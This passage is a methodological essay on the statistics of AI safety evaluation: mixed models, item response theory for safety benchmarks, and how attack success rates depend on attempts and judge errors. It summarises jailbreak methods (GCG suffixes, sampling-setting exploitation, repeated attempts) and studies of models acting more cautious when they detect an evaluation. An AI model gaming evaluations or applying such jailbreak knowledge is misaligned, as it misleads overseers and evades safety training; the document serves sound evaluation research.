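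Miller's paired comparison removes the shared prompt effects too, by subtracting a covariance. The mixed model also estimates how much prompts differ in their effect on the two models, and it can do the same for scenarios and raters.

### The dispute over random slopes

The last calculation assumed that scenarios affect both models equally. That is often unrealistic, since one developer may have trained its model hard against cyberattack requests and another against medical misinformation. Suppose that half of the scenario variance, 0.004, is specific to a model. The standard error of the difference then rises from 0.021 to

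√(0.00045 + 2 × 0.004/20) = 0.029

A five-point gap between the models would be 2.4 standard errors under the first assumption and 1.7 under the second. An analyst who leaves out the scenario-by-model term could report a significant difference that would disappear with other scenarios.

Terms like this one are called random slopes because they let the effect of the model vary across scenarios. Barr and colleagues argue that a test of a hypothesis planned in advance should include every random slope the design allows. They simulated experiments in which 24 people saw every word and every word appeared in both conditions, like prompts put to two models. When there was no real effect, analyses with only random intercepts produced false positives in 44% of experiments with 12 words and 50% of those with 24. With all the slopes included, the figures were 5.9% and 5.6%.

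Including the slopes also only slightly reduced the ability to detect real effects. After correction for false positives, the full models detected a real effect in 59% of the experiments with 24 words, compared with 53% for the intercept-only models.

Baayen and colleagues use a likelihood ratio test to decide whether to keep random slopes. They compare a model that includes the slopes with a simpler one that omits them, and drop the slopes if the simpler model does not fit significantly worse. In their reaction-time example, the estimated correlation between intercepts and slopes was exactly −1, a sign that the model was too complex for 18 observations. The test gave p = 0.23, so they dropped the slopes, even though they had constructed the data with slopes that varied.

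That example illustrates Barr and colleagues' main objection, which is that a test on a small data set can easily miss real variation, and researchers plan experiments to detect average effects rather than variation in those effects. Choosing a model based on the data also gives analysts many options, some of them self-serving. When a model fails to fit, Barr and colleagues suggest removing the correlations between random effects before removing any slopes.

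The false positive rates depend on the simulation's settings. The slope variances came from the same range as the noise variance, so the slopes were often large. Intercept-only models would produce fewer false positives where conditions affect all items similarly. The simulated data also met every distributional assumption, which real data rarely do.

It is reasonable to expect substantial random slopes in comparisons between AI models. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) found that on multilingual reasoning tasks the interaction between benchmark and model accounted for 46.3% of the variance, more than the models' overall differences. This result concerns whole benchmarks rather than single prompts, but it shows that a model's lead on one set of tasks need not carry over to another. Kuhn and Couch deliberately used only random intercepts, although their three models each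 answered the same questions three times. They found no significant difference between the models, so the simplification did not produce a false discovery, but it might in a comparison with a borderline result.

### The average prompt and the average over prompts

A mixed model on the logit scale does not give the population rate directly. Suppose a tested model has an intercept of −3, prompts vary around it with a standard deviation of 2, and there are no other random effects. A prompt of average strength then has a harm probability of 4.7%. The average probability over all prompts is about 13%, and it would be easy to publish the 4.7% as the model's harm rate by mistake.

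| Strength of prompt | Logit | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | −7 | 0.1% |
| One below | −5 | 0.7% |
| Average | −3 | 4.7% |
| One above | −1 | 27% |
| Two above | 1 | 73% |

Strong prompts raise the average far more than weak prompts lower it, because a probability of 5% can rise by up to 95 percentage points but fall by at most 5. The 4.7% is still informative as the median across prompts. But a developer who expects a million varied attacks should plan for 130,000 harmful responses rather than 47,000.

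The analyst can estimate the population rate from a fitted model by drawing many sets of random effects from their estimated distributions, converting each resulting logit into a probability, and averaging the probabilities. The draws should include every factor the claim generalises over, so they should usually include scenario and rater effects too.

Averaging over prompts also changes comparisons between models. If a second model has an intercept of −2, its harm probability on the average prompt is 12%, 2.5 times the first model's. Over all prompts, its rate is about 22%, 1.7 times the first model's 13%. The two models differ by 1 on the logit scale for any given prompt, but the logits of their population rates differ by only 0.67. A coefficient from a mixed model is therefore usually larger than one from an ordinary logistic regression on the same data, even when both are correct.

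### Mixed models in AI evaluation

The most prominent test of this approach on AI benchmarks is a study by Keller and colleagues at NIST. They evaluated 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study. The mixed model's estimates for the wider population of questions were close to the simple averages. Running more trials per question also narrowed the simple method's intervals, but less than using the mixed model did.

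The study also supports Clark's argument because some pairs of models differed significantly on the exact questions in the benchmark but not in the accuracy they would have on similar questions. A reader who assumed that the first result also applied to similar questions would repeat the mistake Clark criticized in psychologists' work.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about formal logic. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the penguin task, but their scores varied more from question to question. In red-teaming, the same attack success rate could similarly come from a few prompts that nearly always work or from many that sometimes do.

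NIST claims narrower intervals only for mixed models that are "well specified". The assumption that prompt effects follow a normal distribution may be less reasonable for harm than for accuracy. If most prompts never elicit harm and a handful almost always do, a single normal distribution describes neither group well. NIST counts it in favour of mixed models that they offer some ways to check such assumptions.

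HiBayES emphasizes partial pooling more, which lets results on one task inform the estimates for related tasks. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for costly tests of AI agents, which may yield fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. In their first worked example, which has far more data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%).

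The 95% intervals that Luettgau and colleagues report are practically the same as ordinary 95% intervals for the same data, which are about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Pooling adds almost nothing when each domain has over a thousand items. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional standard errors are too narrow here and invite overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval.

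The HiBayES paper is more convincing on the overall score. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning, whereas the paper's model puts overall performance about halfway between the two domains. The difference comes from the choice of estimand, however, and averaging the two domain scores would give much the same result without a hierarchical model.

The example also shows how much the priors could matter in a smaller test. Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior under which the standard deviation between domains is very probably below 0.2 on the logit scale, but the two domains turned out to be 1.8 apart. Thousands of answers easily overrode the prior, but ten prompts per scenario might not, and a red team that copied the prior could make a dangerous scenario look ordinary. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before the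 analysis, which would reveal the problem.

They also treat two models as performing equally if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs care because a small test produces a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one even if the models differ considerably.

### When the narrower interval is suspect

Burnat and Davidson (2026) directly compare methods on safety data in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested whether models refuse more often when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 prompts, each in two wordings and three framings (evaluation, live use or neutral), and collected seven responses to every version. In one analysis, they compared OLMo-3 before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, to test whether this training changed how the evaluation framing affected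 refusals.

An ordinary logistic regression with standard errors clustered by prompt estimated the change at 0.48 on the logit scale, with a standard error of 0.246. The 95% interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.96, so the result is borderline (p = 0.050). A Bayesian mixed model of the same responses estimated the change at 0.67, with an interval little more than half as wide (0.39 to 0.94) and a probability of almost 100% that the change was positive.

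Burnat and Davidson attribute this partly to assuming that prompts are exchangeable and have normally distributed effects, which replaces the weaker assumptions behind clustering. They also blame the Laplace-type approximation, which makes the tails of the distribution too thin in small samples. They leave a full MCMC fit to future work.

The choice of random effects is another likely cause. The mixed model had a random intercept for each prompt but no random slopes, so it assumed that training changed the effect of the framing equally for all 20 prompts. That change should be judged against how much it varies from prompt to prompt, which the model left out. Barr and colleagues' simulations show that intercept-only models can perform badly when such variation exists. The difference in scale adds to the suspicion, because coefficients from a mixed model tend to be larger than those from a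 pooled regression, so we would expect a wider interval around them.

Burnat and Davidson did not rely on the mixed model for their main conclusions because they judged that 20 prompts were too few to estimate variance components well. They planned to use a mixed model as a check in a study with at least 480 prompts. Resampling whole prompts gave an interval from 0.04 to 1.03, which agrees with the clustered analysis.

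A narrow interval can therefore come from efficient use of the data or from an assumption that hides some of the variation, and the analyst cannot tell which from the width alone. The analyst can find out by simulating many tables with a known population rate and realistic slopes, fitting the planned model to each, and counting how often the interval contains the true rate. Keller and colleagues included simulated data in their study for this kind of check. A red team can run this check before collecting any responses, using the numbers of prompts and raters its budget allows.

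## The case for estimating each prompt's difficulty with item response theory

A mixed model summarises the differences between prompts in a variance. Item response theory (IRT) also estimates a difficulty for each prompt. Exam boards use it to compare candidates who answered different questions, as in the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. In a safety test, the AI models are the test-takers, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

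### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, has one term for the AI model and one for the prompt:

logit P(safe) = θ_m − b_i

Here θ_m is the ability of AI model m and b_i is the difficulty of prompt i. If they are equal, the chance of a safe response is 50%.

This is the crossed logistic model for a red-team table with most of its terms removed. Without the scenario, rater and interaction terms, the log-odds of a harmful response are β_m + p_i. Counting safe responses instead of harmful ones reverses the signs, so θ_m is −β_m, and b_i is p_i, the prompt's strength as an attack. With β_m = −3 and p_i = 1, the ability is 3, the difficulty is 1, and the chance of a safe response is logistic(2), or 88%. (The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability.)

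Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, checked the equivalence on 166 runs of AI coding agents, each attempting the same 500 programming tasks. Bulut fitted a crossed mixed model with extra terms for each agent's language model and surrounding software, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.999 with Rasch estimates from a dedicated IRT program.

IRT tends to swap the fixed and random factors. The usual fitting method treats test-takers as draws from a normal distribution and each question's parameters as fixed. This suits an exam board with thousands of candidates and a bank of questions that it reuses. But a standard IRT analysis therefore describes only the prompts in the bank. To generalise to unwritten prompts, the analyst has to add a distribution for the difficulties, as Bulut's mixed model does.

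If every AI model answers the same prompts, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as a simple average would, because the ability estimate depends only on the number of safe responses. *Models*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, gives this as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. The Rasch model is more useful when some responses are missing. If one AI model faced mostly weak attacks and another mostly strong ones, their harm rates are not comparable, but their abilities can be if enough other AI models answered both kinds of prompt. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates data with such gaps and finds that IRT recovers the true ranking where simple averages fail. Its simulated data follow an IRT model, however, so the result applies only where IRT's assumptions hold.

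### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that all prompts separate safer from less safe AI models equally well. In practice, a plainly worded request for a bomb recipe might draw refusals from every model with decent safety training and compliance from the rest, while the response to a long, confusing role-play might depend mostly on luck. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) therefore gives each prompt a discrimination a_i as well as a difficulty:

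P(safe) = logistic(a_i(θ_m − b_i))

Suppose two prompts both have a difficulty of 0, but the "blunt" one has a discrimination of 0.5 and the "sharp" one a discrimination of 2.

| Ability of AI model | P(safe), blunt prompt | P(safe), sharp prompt | Information, blunt | Information, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 12% | 0.059 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 0.059 | 0.42 |
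| 2 | 73% | 98% | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% | 0.037 | 0.010 |

An AI model of ability 0 has an even chance of responding safely to each prompt. As ability increases from −1 to 1, that chance rises by 24 percentage points on the blunt prompt and by 76 on the sharp one.

### Information and adaptive testing

The last two columns of the table show the Fisher information, which measures how much one response narrows down an AI model's ability:

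I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The formula squares the slope of the probability curve, aP(1 − P), and divides the result by the variance of a yes/no response, P(1 − P). A steeper slope makes a response more informative, and a larger variance makes it less so.

The information from separate prompts adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total. At ability 0, four prompts like the sharp one give a standard error of 0.5, and it would take 64 like the blunt one to match that. A model at ability 3 almost never fails the sharp prompt, so the blunt one gives more information there, but measuring such a safe model well requires harder prompts.

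Adaptive testing uses this formula to choose prompts one at a time. It requires a bank of prompts whose parameters are already known from other AI models. The test typically starts from an ability estimate of 0, picks the most informative prompt at that level, collects a response, updates the estimate, and repeats. With a standard normal prior, a safe response to the sharp prompt raises the estimate from 0 to 0.52, while the same response to the blunt prompt raises it only to 0.24. After a safe response to the sharp prompt, the program would look for another prompt with high discrimination and a difficulty near 0.52.

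The harm rate on the chosen prompts does not by itself show how safe the AI model is, because the program selects prompts that the model fails about half the time. Even a safe model can therefore fail many of them. To estimate the tested-set rate for the whole bank, the evaluator can use the final ability estimate to calculate the chance of a harmful response to every prompt, then average those chances. Errors in the prompts' parameters carry over into this average.

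### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL separately to each of the eight safety benchmarks in their table of 192 AI models, so each AI model received up to eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete data to look for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations between scores.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. If the eight abilities were unrelated and equally variable, any three would account for 37.5% of the total variance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three factors but consider only "at least two" to be firmly established. In a separate analysis of the individual prompts, two factors scored best on one common criterion, and adding a third factor improved predictions for held-out AI models much less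 than adding the second had.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for fixed phrases |

The third column suggests another explanation for the factors. The four benchmarks in the first group all use language models as judges, and the two in the last group are the only ones that rely on fixed phrases. A judge could create correlations if it scores some AI models' responses wrongly because of their style, though not if it is equally strict with every model. For example, a phrase search would miss an AI model's unusually worded refusals on both benchmarks that use it. AdvBench also seems an odd fit for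 "contextual harm", since it tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise statistical patterns and need validation. Running all the raters on all the responses would help separate the two explanations.

The negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is harder to explain this way, because the benchmarks for both use similar raters. OR-Bench-Hard scores AI models on answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on it correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate at 0.89 with each other. AI models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more of these harmless ones too.

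Averaging the three benchmarks hides this trade-off and is also statistically inefficient, because the scores partly cancel out. Using 25 adaptively chosen prompts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the ranking on the plain average with a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging. The reversed average is easier to measure precisely, but that is not a reason to maximise it, because it measures strictness and an AI model that refused every request would come top.

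### How many prompts are enough

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether short tests could replace the full benchmarks. They estimated the prompts' parameters on 75% of the AI models and tried the short tests on the other 25%, repeating this for 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen prompts (1% to 3% of each benchmark) gave estimates of the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts did. The model rankings from the adaptively chosen prompts had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings.

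The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks quickly as tests get longer. At 25 prompts it was 4% to 21%, and at 50 prompts random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks. For an average over all eight, with the directions aligned, random selection needed about 55 prompts to match 25 adaptive ones, and beyond 100 prompts the two methods differed little. A fixed test with the same prompts for every AI model did better than random selection at 10 to 50 prompts and worse in longer tests.

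In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied six benchmarks with fewer AI models. They looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of ten held-out AI models correlated at 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Prompts | AI models | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random prompts |
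|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Spagliardi and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts than the whole benchmark wherever it reached the threshold. This range excludes HarmBench, where random prompts did equally well. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts already gave a correlation of 0.93, a saving of more than 99% without any IRT. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating prompts. Adaptive testing soon uses these up, and larger random samples increasingly include them.

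On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, far fewer than any other method needed. This may be because setting aside ten AI models left only 19 for estimating the parameters of more than 11,000 prompts.

Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when each response is expensive, perhaps because people have to rate it, and when the evaluator will reuse the bank many times. It doesn't help a red team that has just written 200 new attacks for a single AI model, since nobody has yet estimated their parameters. (Some researchers try to predict difficulty from a prompt's text instead.)

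### Response patterns that do not fit

An IRT model also gives the probability of an AI model's whole pattern of responses. An AI model that handles difficult attacks safely but fails easy ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score is ordinary. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern is, and exam boards use them to look for cheating and careless answers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit could detect AI models that behave more safely during an evaluation than they normally would. They instructed AI models to be as cautious as possible on every prompt, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold that also flags 10% of honest AI models, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the AI model was cautious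 on every prompt, because such a model looks like one that is safer. Comparing each AI model's ability with an earlier estimate detected 84% of the runs with caution on every prompt.

An auditor should treat a flag as a reason to look closer. If 20 of 1,000 AI models were cheating, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest models would flag 18 cheating models and 98 honest ones. Models trained to evade detection may also be harder to catch than ones following an instruction.

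The same idea can identify faulty questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions that more able AI models were less likely to answer correctly. A panel of strong AI models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong answer keys. The questions were multiple-choice and preference items, but a red team could use a similar check. If generally safer AI models get more "harmful" verdicts on a prompt, the team would do well to reread those responses before blaming the models.

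### Too few test-takers

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, whereas AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this difference in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks, using three IRT models and four estimation methods. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few AI models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover question parameters well, and they advise analysts to simulate data from their own fitted model to see how well it recovers the known values.

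Bulut followed this advice with simulated tables of roughly 27 or 54 runs, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. These simulations had no discriminations to estimate. Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty because it depends on how the chance of a safe response changes with ability. If a prompt happens to separate a small group of AI models perfectly by ability, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

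Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured the same prompts' discrimination in the other. The prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, because choosing the highest of several hundred noisy estimates mostly selects ones that are high by chance. Regularisation, which here means priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

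*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar check with 102 AI models. Discrimination estimates from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.61, which the paper calls strong. That is high enough to choose a better-than-average set of prompts, but too low to support claims about a particular prompt. The paper also finds that discrimination estimates agree poorly between languages, so a translated prompt may not keep its parameters.

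Estimating discrimination with the 2PL can help an evaluator choose prompts, but it hardly changes the ranking of AI models that have all answered the same ones. On seven of the eight safety benchmarks, the Rasch model scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues still chose the 2PL, because other tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight and because selecting prompts depends on the differences. In Bulut's data the 2PL fitted better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from the Rasch model.

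### Related models and related prompts

There is also less independent evidence than the number of AI models suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 public leaderboard entries and pointed out that many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting them as independent makes estimates look too precise and tilts the results towards the largest model families. Land and Bikel guarded against this by choosing 114 AI models so that no two had answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

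Of the 192 AI models in the safety study, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen family. Random splits will usually put some of them in the calibration set and others in the test set, so the short tests may do less well on an AI model from a new developer than these results suggest. Holding out whole families would measure any gap.

Adding up the information from each prompt assumes that an AI model's responses to different prompts are independent once we know its ability. Ten prompts built on the same storyline are likely to violate this assumption, and the standard error of the ability will then be too small, for the same reason that an unclustered standard error is. Hardy and colleagues found this kind of dependence among the leaderboard's questions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, add that AI models react systematically to phrasing and formatting, so their errors are not random in the way that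 theories of human testing assume.

Giving each AI model a single ability also restricts how the models can differ. The 2PL has no equivalent of the mixed model's prompt-by-model term, so if model A is safer than model B overall, it must be at least as safe on every prompt with positive discrimination. This is implausible if their developers have concentrated on different harms. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model may resist direct requests but not other kinds of attack. IRT models with several abilities can allow for this, but they need more data. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to individual prompts had up to 25,000 parameters for 134 AI models.

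### Equal harm rates, different abilities

Jo and Wilson point out that two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose model A handles the sharp prompt safely and fails the blunt one, while model B does the opposite. Both have a harm rate of 50%, and the Rasch model gives them the same ability. With a standard normal prior, the 2PL gives A an ability of 0.37 and B an ability of −0.37, because it weights each response by the prompt's discrimination.

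This weighting makes sense for predicting how the two AI models will do on other prompts that measure the same trait, because the response to the more discriminating prompt is better evidence. It is hard to justify for reporting how often an AI model causes harm, because a prompt's discrimination has nothing to do with how severe a harmful response to it is. Jo and Wilson regard average scores and IRT abilities as measures of different things and ask evaluators to say which one they mean.

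Analysts usually drop prompts that get the same verdict from every AI model, because they contain no information about differences between the models. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such questions, many of them safety questions that all the AI models got right. A prompt that drew a harmful response from every AI model would also be dropped, although it might be the red team's most important finding.

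On full benchmarks, using abilities instead of plain safety scores rarely changes the order of AI models, but it can greatly change the distances between them. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between the two measures on all six benchmarks. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, however, AI models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were almost five units of ability apart. Spagliardi and colleagues see this as finer resolution among the safest AI models. Much of the gap comes from the logit scale, on which those two scores are already 3.8 apart. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 0.999 also means a single unsafe response, and one more or one fewer could move the ability considerably.

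### Is refusal an ability?

A tendency to refuse is not an ability in the everyday sense of something a person can do, where more is better. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning stable features that determine how a system would behave under various conditions. It criticizes evaluators for often confusing the two with each other and with observed scores. Voudouris is also an author of the safety study that calls its estimates abilities.

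Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that standard IRT is unsuitable for propensities because both too much and too little can cause failure. They replace the rising curve of the 2PL with a hill:

P(success) = A × logistic(a(θ − b_l)) × logistic(a(b_u − θ))

Success is likely when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and A scales the curve's peak to 1. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the 2PL. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the formula by prompting six families of AI models towards either extreme of four propensities, which included risk aversion but not refusal. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and adding capabilities improved the predictions.

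The 2PL is still a reasonable description of a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, because refusing more always raises the score. But the resulting ability estimate doesn't measure overall safety. An AI model that refused everything would have the highest possible ability on HarmBench and the lowest on OR-Bench-Hard. A developer presumably wants something in between, which can't be measured on either scale alone.

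The word "ability" fits better when an attack is disguised. To refuse a harmful request hidden in a poem, an AI model has to recognise the harm, which takes skill. But a response alone rarely shows whether an AI model failed to notice the harm or noticed it and complied anyway. A high score can also be ambiguous. WMDP (Bio) asks questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe, so an AI model can earn a high "latent safety ability" on that benchmark by knowing very little biology.

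## The case that attack success rates need better definitions before better models

Averages, mixed models and IRT all analyze a finished table of verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues object that red teams often fill in this table without first defining what counts as success, which attacks they are sampling, or how many tries the attacker gets. If so, a better analysis of the table will not make up for the missing definitions.

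The argument applies only to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. When red teaming is a search for examples, a single bomb recipe is enough to prove that a model will sometimes write one.

### What an attack success rate estimates

The argument has four premises:

1. People compare attack success rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is more effective, so they treat each rate as an estimate of some wider quantity.
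2. That quantity is well defined only relative to a threat model, which specifies a success criterion, a distribution of attack goals and a set of conditions.
3. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence.
4. Each rate must also be an accurate measurement of its own quantity, which they call measurement validity.

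They conclude that many published comparisons do not support the claims people draw from them, because the estimands differ or the measurements are poor.

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system and how. The threat model here is probabilistic, meaning it specifies how common each kind of goal is. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as help with a phishing website. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts and access to the model's settings. The success criterion is the verdict of an ideal rater, perhaps an expert applying the developer's usage policy. The actual judge only approximates that verdict.

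A precise definition can still be a bad one. A red team could define harm as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, without learning anything about safety.

A comparison of two-year survival on a new medical treatment with three-year survival on the old one lacks conceptual coherence, and no number of patients would make it fair. Chouldechova and colleagues find similar mismatches in red teaming, partly because an attack success rate is usually calculated over goals rather than individual attacks, and evaluators can combine many attempts at a goal into one verdict in several ways.

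Suppose an attacker has two prompt templates, each of which works on a different half of the goals. The attack success rate is 100% if a goal counts as achieved when either template works, but 50% if the evaluator reports only the better template's result. Some papers use "Top-1" for the first rate, and others use it for the second. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a much stricter measure, which counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds. That suits an evaluator who wants to know how reliable an attack is, but most attackers need only one success.

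### One attempt against 392

The main example of a mismatch comes from a 2023 study of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to the prompt and improves it over 500 steps. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

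GCG got one response per goal, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful. If a prompt had a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

To test whether the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Changing the settings mainly increased the benefit of repeated attempts.

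Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which are ways of altering a prompt or a model's settings to get past its safety training. Each jailbreak had about 50 attempts per goal, but the unaltered requests were tried only once, which gave a baseline success rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature, the baseline rose to 83%. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating the unaltered requests seems to work about as well as most of the jailbreaks.

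The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on the model Vicuna with 50 harmful requests. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 responses per request, while a science-fiction template succeeded on 32% with one response. When both attacks could use up to five responses, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

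### Judges that err differently on different models

Even if two rates have the same estimand, the prompts or the judge may measure it badly. The "harmful" prompts in the 17-jailbreak comparison included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The comparison also had ten prompts about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy.

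Errors by the judge follow a simple formula. Let h be the true harm rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that it marks harmful. The expected observed rate is

observed rate = t × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose models A and B both have a true harm rate of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from either. Its false-alarm rate is 2% on model A. On model B it is 10%, perhaps because B tends to repeat the dangerous request while refusing it. The observed rates are then

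- Model A: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.4%
- Model B: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14%

Model B looks more than twice as harmful as model A, although the two are equally safe.

Adding a random effect does not correct for a judge's bias against one model. With only one judge, the analyst cannot tell that bias from a real difference between the models. With several judges, a random term for each judge-model pair would widen the interval, but this assumes that the biases average out to zero. If every judge mistakes model B's refusals for compliance, the estimate will still be wrong.

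A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second.

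What does remove the gap is a sample of responses with trusted human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges, solves the formula for the true rate:

h = (observed rate − f)/(t − f)

This gives (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 for model A and (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 for model B, both 5%. Each model needs its own labels. A red team that used the average false-alarm rate of 6% for both models would get 0.5% for A and 9.5% for B, a wider gap than between the uncorrected rates of 6.4% and 14%.

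False-alarm rates of this size are realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The second set is harder to judge because it leaves out explicit refusals. The best judge had false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on the two sets, respectively. The results for another widely used judge, from JailbreakBench, imply a rate of about 12% on the second set.

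The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

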